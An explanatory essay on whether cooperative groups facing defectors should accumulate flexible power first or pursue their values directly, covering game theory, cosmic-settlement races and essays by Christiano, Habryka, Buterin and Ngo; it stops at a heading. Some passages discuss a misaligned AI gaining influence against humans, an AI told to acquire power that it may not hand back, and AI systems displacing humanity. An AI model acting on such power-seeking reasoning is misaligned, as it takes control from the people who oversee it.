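# Whether cooperative agents should build power first or pursue their values directly when facing defectors

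## The choice facing a cooperative coalition

A cooperative coalition is a group of agents who would keep a mutually beneficial agreement if others kept it too. A defector takes advantage of others' restraint instead of returning it. A coalition facing defectors can gain capability and influence now and act on its values later, act on its values from the start, or try to limit the competition itself. How such a coalition should use its resources is an old problem in strategy and politics, and since the late 1990s economists and philosophers have also treated it as a problem about the very long-run future.

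Two hypothetical groups each own 100 units of wealth and earn 5% a year on it. One reinvests all its income, while the other spends half on what it cares about, say schools and clinics, and reinvests the rest. After 50 years the saver owns about 1,147 units and the spender 344, but the spender has also put 244 units into schools and clinics. After 100 years the saver owns 13,150 units and the spender 1,181, so the spender's share of their combined wealth has fallen from half to about 8%.

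This does the spender no harm if the saver leaves the spender alone. But if wealth buys armies, land or votes and the saver is willing to use them, the spender's schools and clinics last only as long as the saver permits. Perhaps the spender should have saved more, or perhaps the two groups could have agreed early on to limit what either of them built up. Whether such an agreement was possible depends on what kind of actor the saver is.

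### The prisoner's dilemma and two kinds of defector

Game theorists usually start from the prisoner's dilemma, a model of why two parties can fail to reach an outcome that both prefer. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised it at the RAND Corporation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Prisoner's Dilemma*, they had two colleagues play the game a hundred times in a row in early 1950, and the mathematician Albert Tucker later added the story about prison sentences to explain it to psychologists. In the version below, two groups, A and B, each choose whether to keep to a limit on weapons or exceed it. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

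| | B keeps the limit | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the limit** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A arms** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each group gets the "reward" of 3 if both keep the limit and the "punishment" of 1 if both arm. A group that arms alone gets the "temptation" payoff of 5 and leaves the other with the "sucker" payoff of 0. If B keeps the limit, A gets 3 by keeping it too and 5 by arming. If B arms, A gets 0 by keeping the limit and 1 by arming. A does better to arm in either case, so arming "strictly dominates" keeping the limit, in the terminology of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. B can reason in the same way, so both arm and get 1 each when they could have had 3. This argument depends only on the order of the payoffs. It covers a single encounter, and groups that expect to meet again face different incentives.

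Both groups in the table defect, but both would prefer the top left cell, so they have a reason to accept a penalty for arming. Suppose a treaty imposes a penalty of 2.5 on any group that arms. Arming against a restrained neighbour then yields 2.5, less than the 3 from restraint, and arming against an armed neighbour yields −1.5, less than the 0 from restraint. Restraint is now the better choice whatever the other group does, so defectors of this kind can be led to cooperate by changing their incentives. Each group also has a reason to sign the treaty, since it raises the group's payoff from 1 to 3.

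B might instead like having weapons for their own sake, so that it gets 5 from arming alone, 3 when both arm, 1 when both keep the limit and 0 from keeping it alone. (If both groups had this ranking, the game would be what textbooks call Deadlock.) The penalty of 2.5 would no longer work, because B would still do better by arming, whatever the other group did. A penalty above 4 would work, but somebody would have to impose it by force, because the treaty would take B from 3 to 1 and B would never agree to it.

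An unconditional defector is a more extreme case, because no offer or threat would make it cooperate. The standard example is the "locust", a being or civilisation that wants only to expand and consume. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who used the example in his July 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, compared dealing with locusts to playing against a program that defects whatever the other player does. Restraint towards such a program gains nothing, because it will defect anyway.

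Some defectors would have honoured a treaty and others never would, but both kinds make the same move in a single encounter. A coalition that sees a neighbour arming therefore does not yet know which kind it has met, and the right response to one can be a bad mistake with the other.

### Power, and when to spend it

Power here means flexible influence, or resources and control that a group can later put to almost any purpose. The idea comes from *The strategy-stealing assumption* by the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2019), who cared about flexibility because people do not yet know what they want in the long run. Money, territory and general-purpose technology are all flexible. A clinic is much less flexible, because whoever builds one has already decided how to use the money.

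Some influence is not flexible. Christiano imagined a parliament whose obscure rules allow clever manoeuvres that favour one set of values and that supporters of other values cannot reuse. He also pointed out that helping people who share one's aims gives influence to them rather than to oneself. This is a sensible strategy only for a group whose values are common.

A power-first strategy means building flexible influence now and using it to advance one's values later. Direct pursuit means devoting resources to one's values, and following them in one's methods, from the start. Both definitions cover how an agent uses its resources and how it behaves, and an agent can follow one strategy in its spending and the other in its conduct. For example, a party that wants honest government might take a power-first approach to its budget by spending all its money on winning the next election, but still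 pursue its values directly by refusing to lie to voters.

A group can also split its budget between building power and pursuing its values. The next table compares the earlier group, with 100 units and a 5% return, to a rival that starts at the same size and reinvests everything.

| Share of income spent on values | Total spent by year 50 | Wealth at year 50 | Share of combined wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
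| None | 0 | 1,147 | 50% |
| One tenth | 89 | 903 | 44% |
| Half | 244 | 344 | 23% |
| All | 250 | 100 | 8% |

The bottom two rows show that over 50 years, a group that spends all its income puts only about 6 units more into its values than a group that spends half, and ends up with less than a third of the wealth. The group that spends a tenth gives up 6 percentage points of its share and gets 89 units of schools and clinics in return. So a group can usually pursue its values while still building power. The figures depend on the rate of return and the period, and they exclude any growth or allies that schools and clinics may bring the group.

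It also matters whether the group divides its income or its capital. Suppose it splits its 100 units once, at the start, and puts 50 into a fund for the future that it never spends from. That fund grows at 5%, as fast as the rival's wealth, so it always stays half the size of the rival's wealth.

Christiano reasoned similarly about a more lopsided case. An AI system whose aims conflict with those of humans controls 1% of the world's resources and spends all of it on shaping the future. Humans control the other 99% and spend a tenth of it on the same thing. He wrote that it would not be surprising if the AI ended up with 10% of the influence instead of 1% (one part against 9.9 gives about 9%). He regarded this as a one-time advantage, and thought that a majority might even recover the lost influence, for example by taxing savers. Under the yearly split in the table, the group that saves less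 keeps losing influence for as long as the two groups save at different rates. How much influence a coalition loses by pursuing its values directly therefore depends heavily on how it arranges that pursuit.

### Waste that everyone regrets, and disadvantages that an agreement may not cure

Competition can go badly for a cooperative coalition in two ways, which Carlsmith thinks writers on the subject too often fail to distinguish.

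One is negative-sum competition, which leaves every participant worse off than some available agreement would. Suppose two shopkeepers on the same street both open on Sundays. Neither gains customers, since people buy the same amount in seven days as in six, and both would rather be at home. But if only one of them closed, the other would take the Sunday trade. An agreement to close on Sundays, with some way to check that both keep it, would make both better off. Arms races between states that would prefer smaller arsenals have the same form. Carlsmith admits that the solution, coordination through credible and stable commitments, is hard to achieve. Still, he is optimistic about many such cases, because nobody involved wants the waste.

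In the other kind of competition, good values are themselves a disadvantage. One shopkeeper on the same street might love trading and not want a day off, while the other wants Sundays with her children. An agreement to close would now give him nothing and take away something he enjoys. His shop will probably outgrow hers because of what he wants out of life, even if he is no better at running it. She might be able to pay him to close, since he has other wants that money can satisfy, but an unconditional defector wants nothing she could offer in exchange. If the town wants her kind of shop to survive, it may have to pass a closing law over the trader's objections.

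Carlsmith describes this kind of disadvantage as a failure of the strategy-stealing assumption, which holds that for any strategy a rival uses to shape the long-run future, an equally large group has an analogous strategy that would give it similar flexible influence. In his main example, civilisations race to settle the universe, and burning up a whole galaxy would let one of them reach the next galaxy 1% faster. Anyone who wants galaxies for some further purpose, however pointless, has a reason to agree not to burn them, including the "paperclip maximiser", the stock example of a machine that wants to turn all matter into paperclips. Locusts have no purpose beyond spreading, so they burn the galaxy, move on, and have no interest in a treaty that would slow everyone down.

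Asked about this example after the talk, Carlsmith called it "a little cheat-sy", because he could give the competitor any values at all, and he made it want for its own sake the very thing that others would bargain away. Such a competitor is conceivable but not necessarily likely. Scruples are a more ordinary source of disadvantage. A group that will not lie, cheat or steal is handicapped against any rival that will, whatever that rival wants. An agreement can sometimes help here, depending on the rival, because many cheats would accept a rule against cheating if it bound everybody.

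### Where the debate came from

The modern debate began with Robin Hanson, an economist, whose *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) modelled interstellar settlement in which nobody can enforce property rights in unclaimed star systems. He concluded that the settlers at the frontier would come to value mainly whatever kept them there. In 2004 the philosopher Nick Bostrom extended the worry to the human future in general, arguing that unguided evolution might remove much of what makes life worth living. Hanson's *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008) added that the outcome at the frontier depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate. In 2012 Carl Shulman replied that a civilisation that cares about welfare can expand almost as fast as one that does not, and turn to welfare afterwards. Christiano proposed the general form of that reply in 2019 as a working approximation for thinking about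 AI, and Carlsmith gave reasons to doubt it in a 2025 talk.

### Three positions and four questions

Three positions have come out of this exchange and older arguments about war and politics. The first is that a coalition should build power before pursuing its values, because without influence it cannot make those values affect the outcome. The second is that it should act on its values from the start, because it may never do what it puts off and because its methods are part of what it stands for. The third is that it should focus on restraining the competition, so that neither its survival nor its values depend on winning.

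Which side is right depends on four questions, and the most obvious is how much harm delay does. If a clinic is postponed by 50 years, the patients who would have used it in the meantime go without it, and a larger clinic later may or may not make up for that. If delay does little harm, the case for building power first becomes much stronger.

The power-first strategy also depends on whether cooperators can copy what defectors do and gain the same influence from it. If they cannot, saving more will not close the gap, and limits on competition start to look necessary.

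When a coalition arms against an unconditional defector, a third party that would gladly have kept a treaty cannot tell from the weapons alone whom they are meant for, and it may arm too. The coalition may then lose partners with whom it could have reached an agreement.

A coalition that builds power first must eventually use it to pursue its original values, but after generations of winning, it may no longer hold them. Value drift is a change in a group's aims that the group would not have endorsed beforehand. If it is common among the powerful, a plan to gain influence first and do good later depends on the intentions of successors the founders will never meet.

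## The case for building power first

A coalition that postpones pursuing its values in order to grow is betting that it can keep up with rivals who want only growth. That looks unlikely in Hanson's 1998 model of interstellar settlement, where whoever devotes the most resources to speed takes the frontier. The modern case for building power first developed from a reply to that model.

### How a race for speed uses up the commons

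Hanson's settlers travel between "oases", mostly stars, in craft he calls seeds. A seed lands and grows into a colony, which later launches its own seeds. Each colony chooses how long to grow before launching, how fast and how far its seeds fly, and how much protection they carry. Whoever lands first at an empty oasis gets it, because nobody can enforce a prior claim against craft moving at a large fraction of the speed of light. When the computer engineer Wei Dai asked about enforcement on a mailing list, Hanson (1998) replied that the resources needed to catch settlers who slip ahead of the colonization wave grow roughly exponentially with their lead.

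A family of colonies grows or shrinks according to the number of seeds that one colony can expect to deliver to the next region:

G = R / (C × A)

R is the stock of resources a colony has built up by launch, minus the fixed amount that launching uses. C is the amount of resources each seed requires, and A is the number of seeds that have to set out for one to survive the flight. The family multiplies when G is above 1 and dies out when it is below 1.

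Suppose every colony grows for 100 years and launches 1,000 seeds, and one in 500 survives, so G is 2. Sooner or later some colony will launch after 90 years instead, with perhaps 800 seeds, of which 1.6 survive on average. Its descendants multiply more slowly than their neighbours, but they reach each new oasis earlier, and the first to arrive at an empty oasis gets it. Another family can then overtake them by leaving even earlier. This continues until G falls to 1, when no family can go faster without dying out. Hanson's first result is therefore that at a stable frontier, an average of only one seed per colony survives to found another colony, and the rest of what the colony produced has gone into speed.

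If seeds face the same risk of destruction in every light year, doubling their resistance to dust and radiation cuts the number needed to its square root. A frontier colony that would need a trillion plain seeds to get one through would need only a million that are twice as tough, or a thousand that are four times as tough. It would therefore be worth using up to a million times as many resources to make each seed twice as tough.

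This outcome doesn't require anyone to want it. Hanson assumed that colonists differ in what they value, that colonies act on their own values, and that the wave of colonisation travels far enough for the fastest settlers to pull ahead. Settlers who stop to build something lasting fall behind the leaders. He compared the process to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. Starlight may be among the resources left behind, since collecting most of a star's light could take too long to benefit a settler in a hurry. The wave leaves few colonists far behind it, and if those few have kept their ancestors' preferences, they rush to catch up instead of building a stable civilisation where they are.

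A cooperative coalition in such a race might be outrun, or it might keep up by turning into the kind of civilisation it had hoped to beat. The strength of the second danger depends on how many generations settlement takes. *Space races*, a later paper on the same problem, points out that Hanson's settlers make short hops, so selection acts over many generations, while settlement by long-range probes would take only a few. However, the long-range model it describes was not designed for maximum speed, and competition might push settlers towards other strategies.

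### Matching the locusts and spending later

In his 2012 reply, Carl Shulman accepts that there is a race but denies that good values slow anyone down in it. He imagined two neighbouring civilisations that start expanding at the same time into an otherwise empty universe. The Eudaimonians want to turn star systems into large numbers of people with rich and happy lives. Their rivals, the Locusts, produce little welfare, or even misery, as they expand. If the Locusts were bound to take nearly everything, there would be little point in the Eudaimonians trying. But an even split without waste would be half as good as the Eudaimonians having the whole universe.

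Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians would get very close to the even split. They plan to expand at nearly the maximum speed until they reach the most distant galaxies available, and only then start using resources for welfare. Until then, their probes do almost exactly what Locust probes do, and the only extra thing they must carry is an instruction to stop.

Shulman guessed that carrying directions about what to do after settlement might slow the journey by about a trillionth. The fastest way to settle space is probably with von Neumann probes, which land, build copies of themselves from local materials and send the copies onward. Such a probe needs an artificial intelligence to run it, star maps and a library of technical knowledge, perhaps many exabytes of data in all. (An exabyte is a billion gigabytes.) The extra directions might add a billionth to that data, and the probe's engines,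 factories and shielding could be orders of magnitude heavier than its data storage. Over 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would fall 0.01 light years behind the Locusts. At close to the speed of light, they would arrive less than four days late.

The directions need not describe a good world in detail. The Eudaimonians could instruct the probe to obey later orders that travel behind the frontier. This would give them a very pure form of flexible influence, because they would have billions of years to decide what they want.

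In an endless universe full of unclaimed resources, spreading even a trillionth slower than the Locusts would be fatal to the Eudaimonians. After a trillion trillion light years they would be a trillion light years behind, and the Locusts would have surrounded them long before. But the universe is expanding, and galaxies recede faster the further away they are, so probes can only ever reach those within a few billion light years. Over that distance, a handicap of a trillionth is too small to matter.

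Geometry shows how small it has to be. Suppose the two civilisations start 10 light years apart and spread in straight lines at constant speeds, without fighting. The Eudaimonians reach a place first if it is closer to them than to the Locusts by more than the distance they have fallen behind. No place can be more than 10 light years closer to them, so once they lag by more than that, they get nothing further out. The table applies this to all the territory within 10 billion light years and ignores the expansion of space.

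| Speed penalty | Lag after 10 billion light years | Eudaimonian share of the territory |
|---|---|---|
| One in a trillion | 0.01 light years | 49.96% |
| One in 10 billion | 1 light year | 46% |
| One in a billion | 10 light years | 12.5% |
| One in 100 million | 100 light years | 0.01% |

The Eudaimonians would still get 46% if Shulman's guess were wrong by a factor of a hundred, but almost nothing if it were wrong by a factor of ten thousand. Civilisations that started further apart could tolerate a larger penalty. Shulman also expected a penalty of a trillionth to be lost among the random effects of meteorites, supernovae and uneven gaps between stars. His argument requires good values to impose an extremely small burden, which is plausible for a line of computer code, but refusing to shell hospitals would burden an army more.

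Under this plan, the Eudaimonians would still incur some of the waste Hanson describes. Early in the race, burning one star system for fuel may decide who gets thousands of others, and a civilisation that wants as many happy lives as possible should burn it. Later, when there is less left to win, Shulman's Locusts would still dismantle whole clusters of galaxies to build telescopes whose observations might speed up the frontier by a trillionth for a while. The Eudaimonians would have stopped such projects well before the end, and would have no reason to burn the last systems they settled.

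In between, there must be a period when the Locusts burn systems that the Eudaimonians preserve, and gain some speed by doing so. Shulman's figure of one trillionth counts only the instructions the probes carry, not this difference. If the difference appears late, it affects little territory. The galaxy-burning example in Carlsmith's talk assumes that it appears early and stays large.

Hanson largely agreed in a comment on Shulman's post. He wrote that a group that held a large part of the initial frontier could end up with a large part of the unburned resources, provided it first competed as aggressively as everyone else. In his view, it should turn to its own purposes only at oases too far behind the frontier to affect the race. He added that this "does require a lot of foresight and self-control". Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding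 a human with that much patience.

His answer works well for probes, because the designers have to be patient only once, when they write the instructions, and the machines then carry out the plan without temptation. Shulman also expected error-correcting codes to keep the instructions intact. A political party or an army can't fix its members' future decisions in this way. They decide afresh every year whether to stop competing yet, and some will have built careers on the competition. Hanson's proviso about the initial frontier also means that the plan preserves a starting position but does little to improve a poor one.

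Other readers asked whether settled systems would be safe from attack, since a civilisation that had to put everything into defence would have nothing left for welfare. Shulman pointed to the huge distances between stars. He conceded that the need for defence might rule out very slow plans, such as spreading the use of a star's energy over trillions of years because each unit allows more computation as the universe cools. A threatened owner could still use the resources quickly. The best time to start spending therefore depends on how hard resources are to hold. Under defence dominance, when resources are much easier to hold than to seize, the Eudaimonians can wait as long as they like. Otherwise they may have to choose between spending early, at some loss, and arming for ever.

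Shulman also saw one advantage for the Eudaimonians. Launching the first probes would take an immense effort by a whole society. Probes that promise to create something of value, or to send resources and information home, would find more backers than pure replicators, which are not an exciting cause. If he is right, good values help a group gain power, at least while it still needs volunteers.

### From starships to any contest for influence

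Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption extends the reply from a race between probes to competition in general. He took the name from a proof about board games such as Hex, in which two players take turns placing pieces and an extra piece never hurts its owner. Suppose the second player had a strategy that always won. The first player could then place a piece anywhere, pretend to be the second player and follow the same strategy. Both would win, which is impossible, so no such strategy exists. The proof requires only that each player can do what the other does and that having more never hurts, so it works even if nobody knows what good play looks like.

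Christiano applied the idea to his case of humans with 99% of the world's resources against an AI system with 1%. The humans can divide into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI, and each group can gain influence the same way the AI does. All 100 players then have equal resources and equally good strategies, so each can expect 1% of the total, and the humans together can expect 99%. The humans may do better, because a large majority can also cooperate to shut the rival down.

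The result is an average, so if the contest ends with a single winner, the humans have a 99% chance of getting everything and a 1% chance of getting nothing. The 99 groups also have to want roughly the same things, or a victory by one may not benefit the rest. And a coalition that starts with a tenth of the world's resources can expect to finish with a tenth. Strategy-stealing gives it reason to believe that its values will not put it at a disadvantage, but no reason to hope that it can defeat whoever holds the other nine tenths.

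Christiano treated the assumption as a default, without claiming it was true, because the struggle to influence the future is roughly symmetrical, since flexible resources work equally well for any owner. Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher, proved versions of the claim for simplified games, and Christiano's post discussed many ways it might fail in practice. He also wanted to be able to argue that a proposed AI design would lead to an acceptable outcome as long as strategy-stealing held, so that whether it held could be examined separately.

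Wei Dai thought the word "assumption" in Christiano's "strategy-stealing assumption" was misleading. He read Christiano as recommending a goal, which was to make the world one where strategy-stealing works. That goal makes sense if achieving it would secure most of what people really want and is not too hard. Otherwise, Dai suggested, people should work on something else, such as getting governments to coordinate or building a lead large enough to stop dangerous systems from appearing. Christiano agreed that the research goal could use a better name.

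Dai's more serious objection was that an AI system that defers to its owners will also defer to their errors, and so will fall behind a rival system that makes no such errors. Some strategies may also be too subtle for the owners to understand, which would make them hard to copy. Christiano replied that he had broad instructions in mind. An owner who orders an AI to start a car company, wrongly believing that car companies are profitable, is stuck with the mistake. But if the owner instead asks it to "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want", the AI chooses the means, and it knows as much as any rival about which resources will be useful.

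Having an agent acquire power for the coalition deals with ignorance about means, but the coalition then holds power only as long as that agent hands it over when asked. Rulers who relied on generals and founders who relied on professional managers faced the same problem. Dai also doubted that a one-time loss of influence to more patient rivals was as harmless as Christiano had made it sound. People might conclude on reflection that they should have cared much more about the long run, and by then much of the future's value could be gone. Christiano shared part of this worry. He feared that people would fail to understand or care about the long-term future, and that some would hand their resources to an AI system that seemed like a good idea at the time, in both cases failing to use a better strategy that was available.

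### Whether good people may refuse power

The argument so far has been about what a coalition can do. Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, has argued that people with good values also ought to build power first. He published "Let goodness conquer all that it can defend" shortly before the United States' 250th anniversary, one day after a companion essay that seemed to recommend the opposite.

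The companion essay, *Do not conquer what you cannot defend*, opens with a fable. A wise king rules so well that the people of neighbouring kingdoms overthrow their leaders and join him. Each new subject strengthens the kingdom against foreign enemies but not against enemies at home. A rival noble poisons the king, takes over and beheads his opponents in the dead king's name. The king's good government had left a worse ruler with a larger kingdom. Many readers took the essay as a general warning against gathering power, and Habryka wrote the second essay to give the other half of his view.

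He argues there against the idea that innocence is the highest form of virtue. He quotes the writer Ozy Brennan, who warns against goals that a corpse could achieve. A corpse never hurts anyone, makes a bad compromise or has to answer for a decision, so a principle that makes death look better than life is flawed. People who want good things to exist have to build them and then protect them from others who want the same resources for something else.

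Habryka's example is the meeting between Robert Oppenheimer, who led the development of the atomic bomb, and President Harry Truman, who ordered its use. Truman later recalled Oppenheimer complaining about his part in the work. Habryka says he has gone back and forth for years over which of them was right, but he argues Truman's side. Truman could not walk away from the problem, and feeling guilty would not have made him any less responsible for what happened next. Anyone who gives up power to avoid guilt leaves the decisions to whoever remains.

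Habryka tests this view on the hardest case he could think of, the European colonisation of North America. He lists horrors including smallpox, looting, rape and the Trail of Tears, the forced removal of Native American peoples from the south-eastern United States in the 1830s, but concludes that colonisation was still worth it because it produced the United States and helped democracy to spread. He accepts that working to bring the settlers to justice may well have been the best use of a good person's effort, and he finds it quite plausible that stopping the first settlers would have been better. But he thinks that people who would have abandoned the whole project were probably mistaken. He infers that things must look very bad before someone can be confident that leaving a flawed institution is right.

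Many commenters objected that he was justifying the means by the results. The settlers wanted land and did not plan whatever good came later. Anyone convinced he is on the side of good could use the same reasoning to justify his actions in advance. One commenter mentioned Napoleon, Alexander and Genghis Khan, whose admirers also described their conquests as spreading something good. Another imagined AI systems that have largely displaced humanity and then poll themselves on whether their creation was good. Trillions of them vote yes, but the vote would not show that replacing humanity was right.

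Another critic argued that the atrocities had achieved nothing. In this commenter's view, slavery held back American freedom rather than making it possible, and it kept much of the South from learning to read. The commenter compared Habryka to someone whose friend is a brilliant doctor who was abused as a child. A good friend would be glad that she had come through it but would never call the abuse worth it.

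Habryka replied that he had stressed the horrors because they made the case so difficult, and that anyone who could have reached the same result by better means should have. He accepted that many of the evils were simply evils, and that fighting them may have been the best thing to do at the time. But he could not see how a comparably good outcome would have happened without Western settlers taking possession of the land in some form. Asked what would have changed his mind, he said the balance would have been negative if the United States had kept slavery or gone on to invade stable civilisations elsewhere. He was unsure what he would think if deliberate brutality had killed as many people as disease did.

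The commenters have the stronger historical argument. Habryka's verdict depends on how North America would have turned out if it had been settled by treaty, trade and immigration, which neither he nor his critics can show. North America is also a poor example of the power-first strategy, in which people with good values build power and then act on those values. Most of the people who built power there had other aims, and much of the good came from later generations who fought those people's heirs for it.

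His point about innocence does not depend on the history. When defectors are present, somebody will end up with the power that a coalition declines, and the coalition is partly responsible for the foreseeable result. That supports being strong more clearly than it supports conquest. One commenter proposed, as common ground with Habryka, that people who want to create good things must be willing and able to fight if necessary. The commenter thinks good wins by deterring fights and attracting others. A coalition could accept this, build its strength first and never attack anyone.

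### What the strategy requires

The power-first strategy makes sense only if agents lose little by waiting. The Eudaimonians lose almost nothing, because most of the matter they claim will still be there when they turn to it, and it will be far more than they could have used at the start. People who need a clinic this year lose more by waiting, and economists' models of saving give ways to compare that loss with the gain from a larger fund later.

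The waiting period may also cause harm. One of Shulman's readers worried that probes might be able to suffer, in which case running out of energy would feel like starving to death. In Hanson's model, almost every seed perishes. Shulman thought the harm would be small compared with the good that followed, because a probe is mostly fuel, engines and shielding, with little room for a mind.

A coalition can copy its rivals' methods only if they also work for people who do not share the rivals' aims. Flying fast, saving money and training engineers meet this condition, but a coalition that wants a population to be free cannot achieve that by terrorising it into obedience. If its opponents rule by terror, it has to find another method that works as well.

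The coalition must also still have the same aims when the time comes to use its power. Shulman's directions can sit unread in a probe for billions of years, but a human coalition has to pass its aims on to new members who joined because it was winning. The longer it waits, the more resources it will have, but the fewer founders will be left to explain what the power was for.

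## The case for acting on one's values from the start

Founders who build power first have to trust later members to do the good that the founders put off. Supporters of direct pursuit would rather not rely on that, for four reasons. First, some values require immediate action. Second, copying a ruthless rival may spread the rival's way of life. Third, a promise to do good later can excuse almost anything in the meantime. Fourth, good conduct that outsiders can see may win allies. A coalition could accept any one of these reasons and reject the others.

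### Values that cannot wait

If building costs do not rise, the saver in the earlier example could fund eleven clinics instead of one by waiting 50 years. A coalition that wants to treat as many people as possible should probably wait in that case. But somebody who dies of tuberculosis this year gets nothing from the eleven clinics. An employer who withholds a worker's wages, invests them and pays eleven strangers 50 years later has still not paid the worker.

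The argument therefore depends on whether the coalition wants a certain amount of good in the world or owes something to particular people. Shulman's Eudaimonians can wait because they do not mind whose lives are happy. A supporter of building power first can also point out that future patients will be just as real as today's, and that there will be eleven times as many of them. Governments and trade unions have a good answer to this because they have made promises to people who are alive now, but a charity that helps strangers has a weaker one.

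Agents can't postpone moral constraints on their methods either. A party that wants honest government might treat honesty as a goal and try to minimize lying overall. It could then tell ten lies in an election campaign to prevent a thousand by a corrupt government. If the party treats honesty as a constraint, it must not lie, even to reduce the total number of lies. It can't wait until after the election to follow this constraint, because lying during the campaign would already violate it.

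Habryka would object that virtue can't consist only of avoiding wrongdoing, since a corpse never lies. But most people who accept constraints also have goals, and they have to act to achieve them. Constraints rule out some ways of gaining power and leave the rest open, so an honest merchant can still get rich. Constraints therefore give a coalition reason to act on its values in how it behaves, but they don't settle how it should divide its budget between building power and pursuing those values directly.

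Acting on one's values from the start can still bring heavy losses. In *The Early Christian Strategy*, an essay on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander gives the example of the Quakers, who founded Pennsylvania as a colony of pacifism and benevolence. Many Quakers went to prison, and some died, because they would not compromise. The British Crown took the colony away from them several times when they refused to pay taxes or swear oaths, and offered self-government back in return for concessions. In one such deal, they agreed to pay taxes that the military could use for purposes other than combat, and the Crown then asked for more. In Alexander's account, when Native Americans attacked the colony in 1755, the Quakers resigned from government so that other colonists could fight without restraint. Resigning meant they did not have to run a war, but it also removed from office the people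 most likely to have limited the war that followed.

### What a society becomes by copying its enemy

A society that defeats a ruthless rival may still lose what it was defending. In *The Parable of the Tribes*, Andrew Bard Schmookler (1984) imagined a group of tribes living within reach of one another. If all of them choose peace, they can all have it. But suppose one wants to expand. It attacks a neighbour, kills the people and takes the land. It conquers another tribe and puts its people to work. A third tribe flees to poor land that nobody else wants, and the aggressor takes its old home. The remaining tribes defend themselves successfully, but only by matching whatever made the aggressor strong, such as its weapons or organisation.

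Schmookler called these outcomes destruction, absorption, withdrawal and imitation. Each one spreads the aggressor's way of life across more of the region. He compared power to a disease that eventually reaches every society in contact with it.

In the parable, a single tribe can end the peace. Suppose there are ten tribes, and each has a 5% chance of turning to conquest in any generation. The chance that all ten stay peaceful is about 60% over one generation and only 8% over five. A world organised for war can therefore arise even if no tribe wants it and most hate it.

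Schmookler thought this process had shaped much of the history of civilisation. By power he meant the ability to get one's way against somebody else's will, which is narrower than flexible influence. Competition favours societies that are good at getting power, whether or not their members live well. Order and decent food help a society fight, so its members may benefit from them for a time. Schmookler compared these people to dairy cows, which a farmer looks after until they are worth more as meat.

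Schmookler thought that competition did not explain everything, since antibiotics, silk and the idea of liberty could spread because people wanted them. He also noted that conquests among modern industrial powers had only a limited effect on the culture of the conquered. He thought conquest was most likely to transform a society when the victor had won because major cultural differences made it more powerful.

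The same condition suggests that imitation is dangerous when the enemy's strength comes from the practices a country is fighting against, such as forced labour and secret police. The country would have to adopt those practices to match that strength. Copying the enemy's rifle, by contrast, would probably leave the country much as it was.

Advocates of building power first reply that the imitation is temporary, since a country can conscript its citizens during a war and send them home afterwards. This is a good reply when the contest has an end, as the Eudaimonians' race does. The tribes' contest has no such end, because another aggressor may appear in any generation. The tribes will also have acquired generals, tax collectors and policemen who would lose their positions if the old ways returned.

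The parable doesn't show that a tribe should refuse to arm. A tribe that refuses may be killed, conquered or driven out, and its values are then unlikely to survive any better than if it had imitated its aggressor. Schmookler does give a coalition reason to be careful about what it copies and to want fewer such contests.

### A promise that can excuse anything

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposes a test for styles of argument in *Galaxy brain resistance* (2025). "Galaxy brain" is internet slang for reasoning so elaborate that it arrives somewhere absurd. The test is how hard it would be to misuse a style of argument to defend something one had already decided to do for other reasons. Buterin compares this to falsifiability in science, since an argument that could justify any conclusion gives no support to the one it reaches.

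"Gain power now, do good later" does badly on this test. Suppose a politician takes money from a company she intends to regulate so that she can win the election. Once in office, she votes for the company's bill so that she can chair a committee. As chair, she does nothing because she hopes to lead the party. Each step makes sense if she is sincere, but a corrupt politician would do the same things and could give the same reasons.

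Somebody who watches her for 20 years therefore learns almost nothing about which kind of politician she is. A group that promises to open a clinic every year is easier to judge. Suppose a sincere group has a 90% chance of keeping this promise each year, and an insincere group has a 30% chance of keeping it for show. Each kept promise then triples the odds that the group is sincere. An observer who starts at even odds reaches 27 to 1 after three kept promises, if the group decides afresh each year. In reality, an insincere group that has started to keep up appearances will probably continue, so the evidence builds up more slowly, though the group still has to pay for the clinics.

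Buterin recommends defending against this kind of reasoning by holding principles about conduct that override clever arguments about results, and by avoiding incentives that would distort one's judgement. He advises people who want to work on AI safety not to join a company that is speeding up progress towards fully autonomous AI. Anyone who takes such a job can tell himself that a careful person on the inside is better than a careless one, and his salary gives him a reason to believe it.

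The argument for building power first can be correct even though it is easy to abuse. Medical students also spend years gaining abilities they will later use for others, and few people suspect them of deception. But medical training has exams and an expected end date, so others can check its progress. A coalition could make its plan easier to check by announcing the date or level of wealth at which it will start spending on its values, and giving outside trustees the power to enforce this. Or it could spend a tenth of its income on its values every year, which cost little in the earlier example and would give outsiders something to inspect throughout.

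Outsiders who cannot check a group's intentions can still see its power growing, and may resist for that reason alone. Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, made this argument in 2024 about people who work on AI safety. He called their community "structurally power-seeking", meaning it tends to do things that greatly increase its power, whatever its members' motives. Its members raise large sums, seek influence in governments and companies, favour people who share their concerns when hiring and awarding grants, and recruit students. Ngo accepted that getting anything done requires some of this, but he thought AI safety advocates did more of it than most comparable groups.

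People often invent good reasons for seeking power after they have decided to seek it. Ngo thought that outsiders therefore sensibly ignore the reasons and look at how a proposal would change the balance of power. He listed several kinds of backlash against AI safety advocates, including criticism of their billionaire donors and the growth of a rival movement for open-source AI. He expected the struggle to become harder as more people realised that control over AI matters, because some of those who joined in would be extremely good at winning. Ngo suggested that advocates work harder on legitimacy, for example by informing the public and designing safeguards against concentrated power. He also wanted them to worry less about whether decision-makers already shared their views and more about whether those decision-makers were competent.

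Some readers objected that Ngo's employer was seeking far more power than the people he was criticising. Others doubted that outsiders minded the power itself. For example, environmentalists want polluters to pay for the damage they do, and polluters would have resisted that however modestly the environmentalists behaved. Another critic blamed poor diplomacy, and thought outsiders saw AI safety advocates as no different from the AI companies.

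Ngo's evidence is a list of examples, which can't show whether people oppose a group because they fear its power or because they dislike its goals. The difference matters because a group can calm people who fear its power by giving some of it up, but this will do little to satisfy people who dislike its goals.

### Whether kindness helped the early Christians

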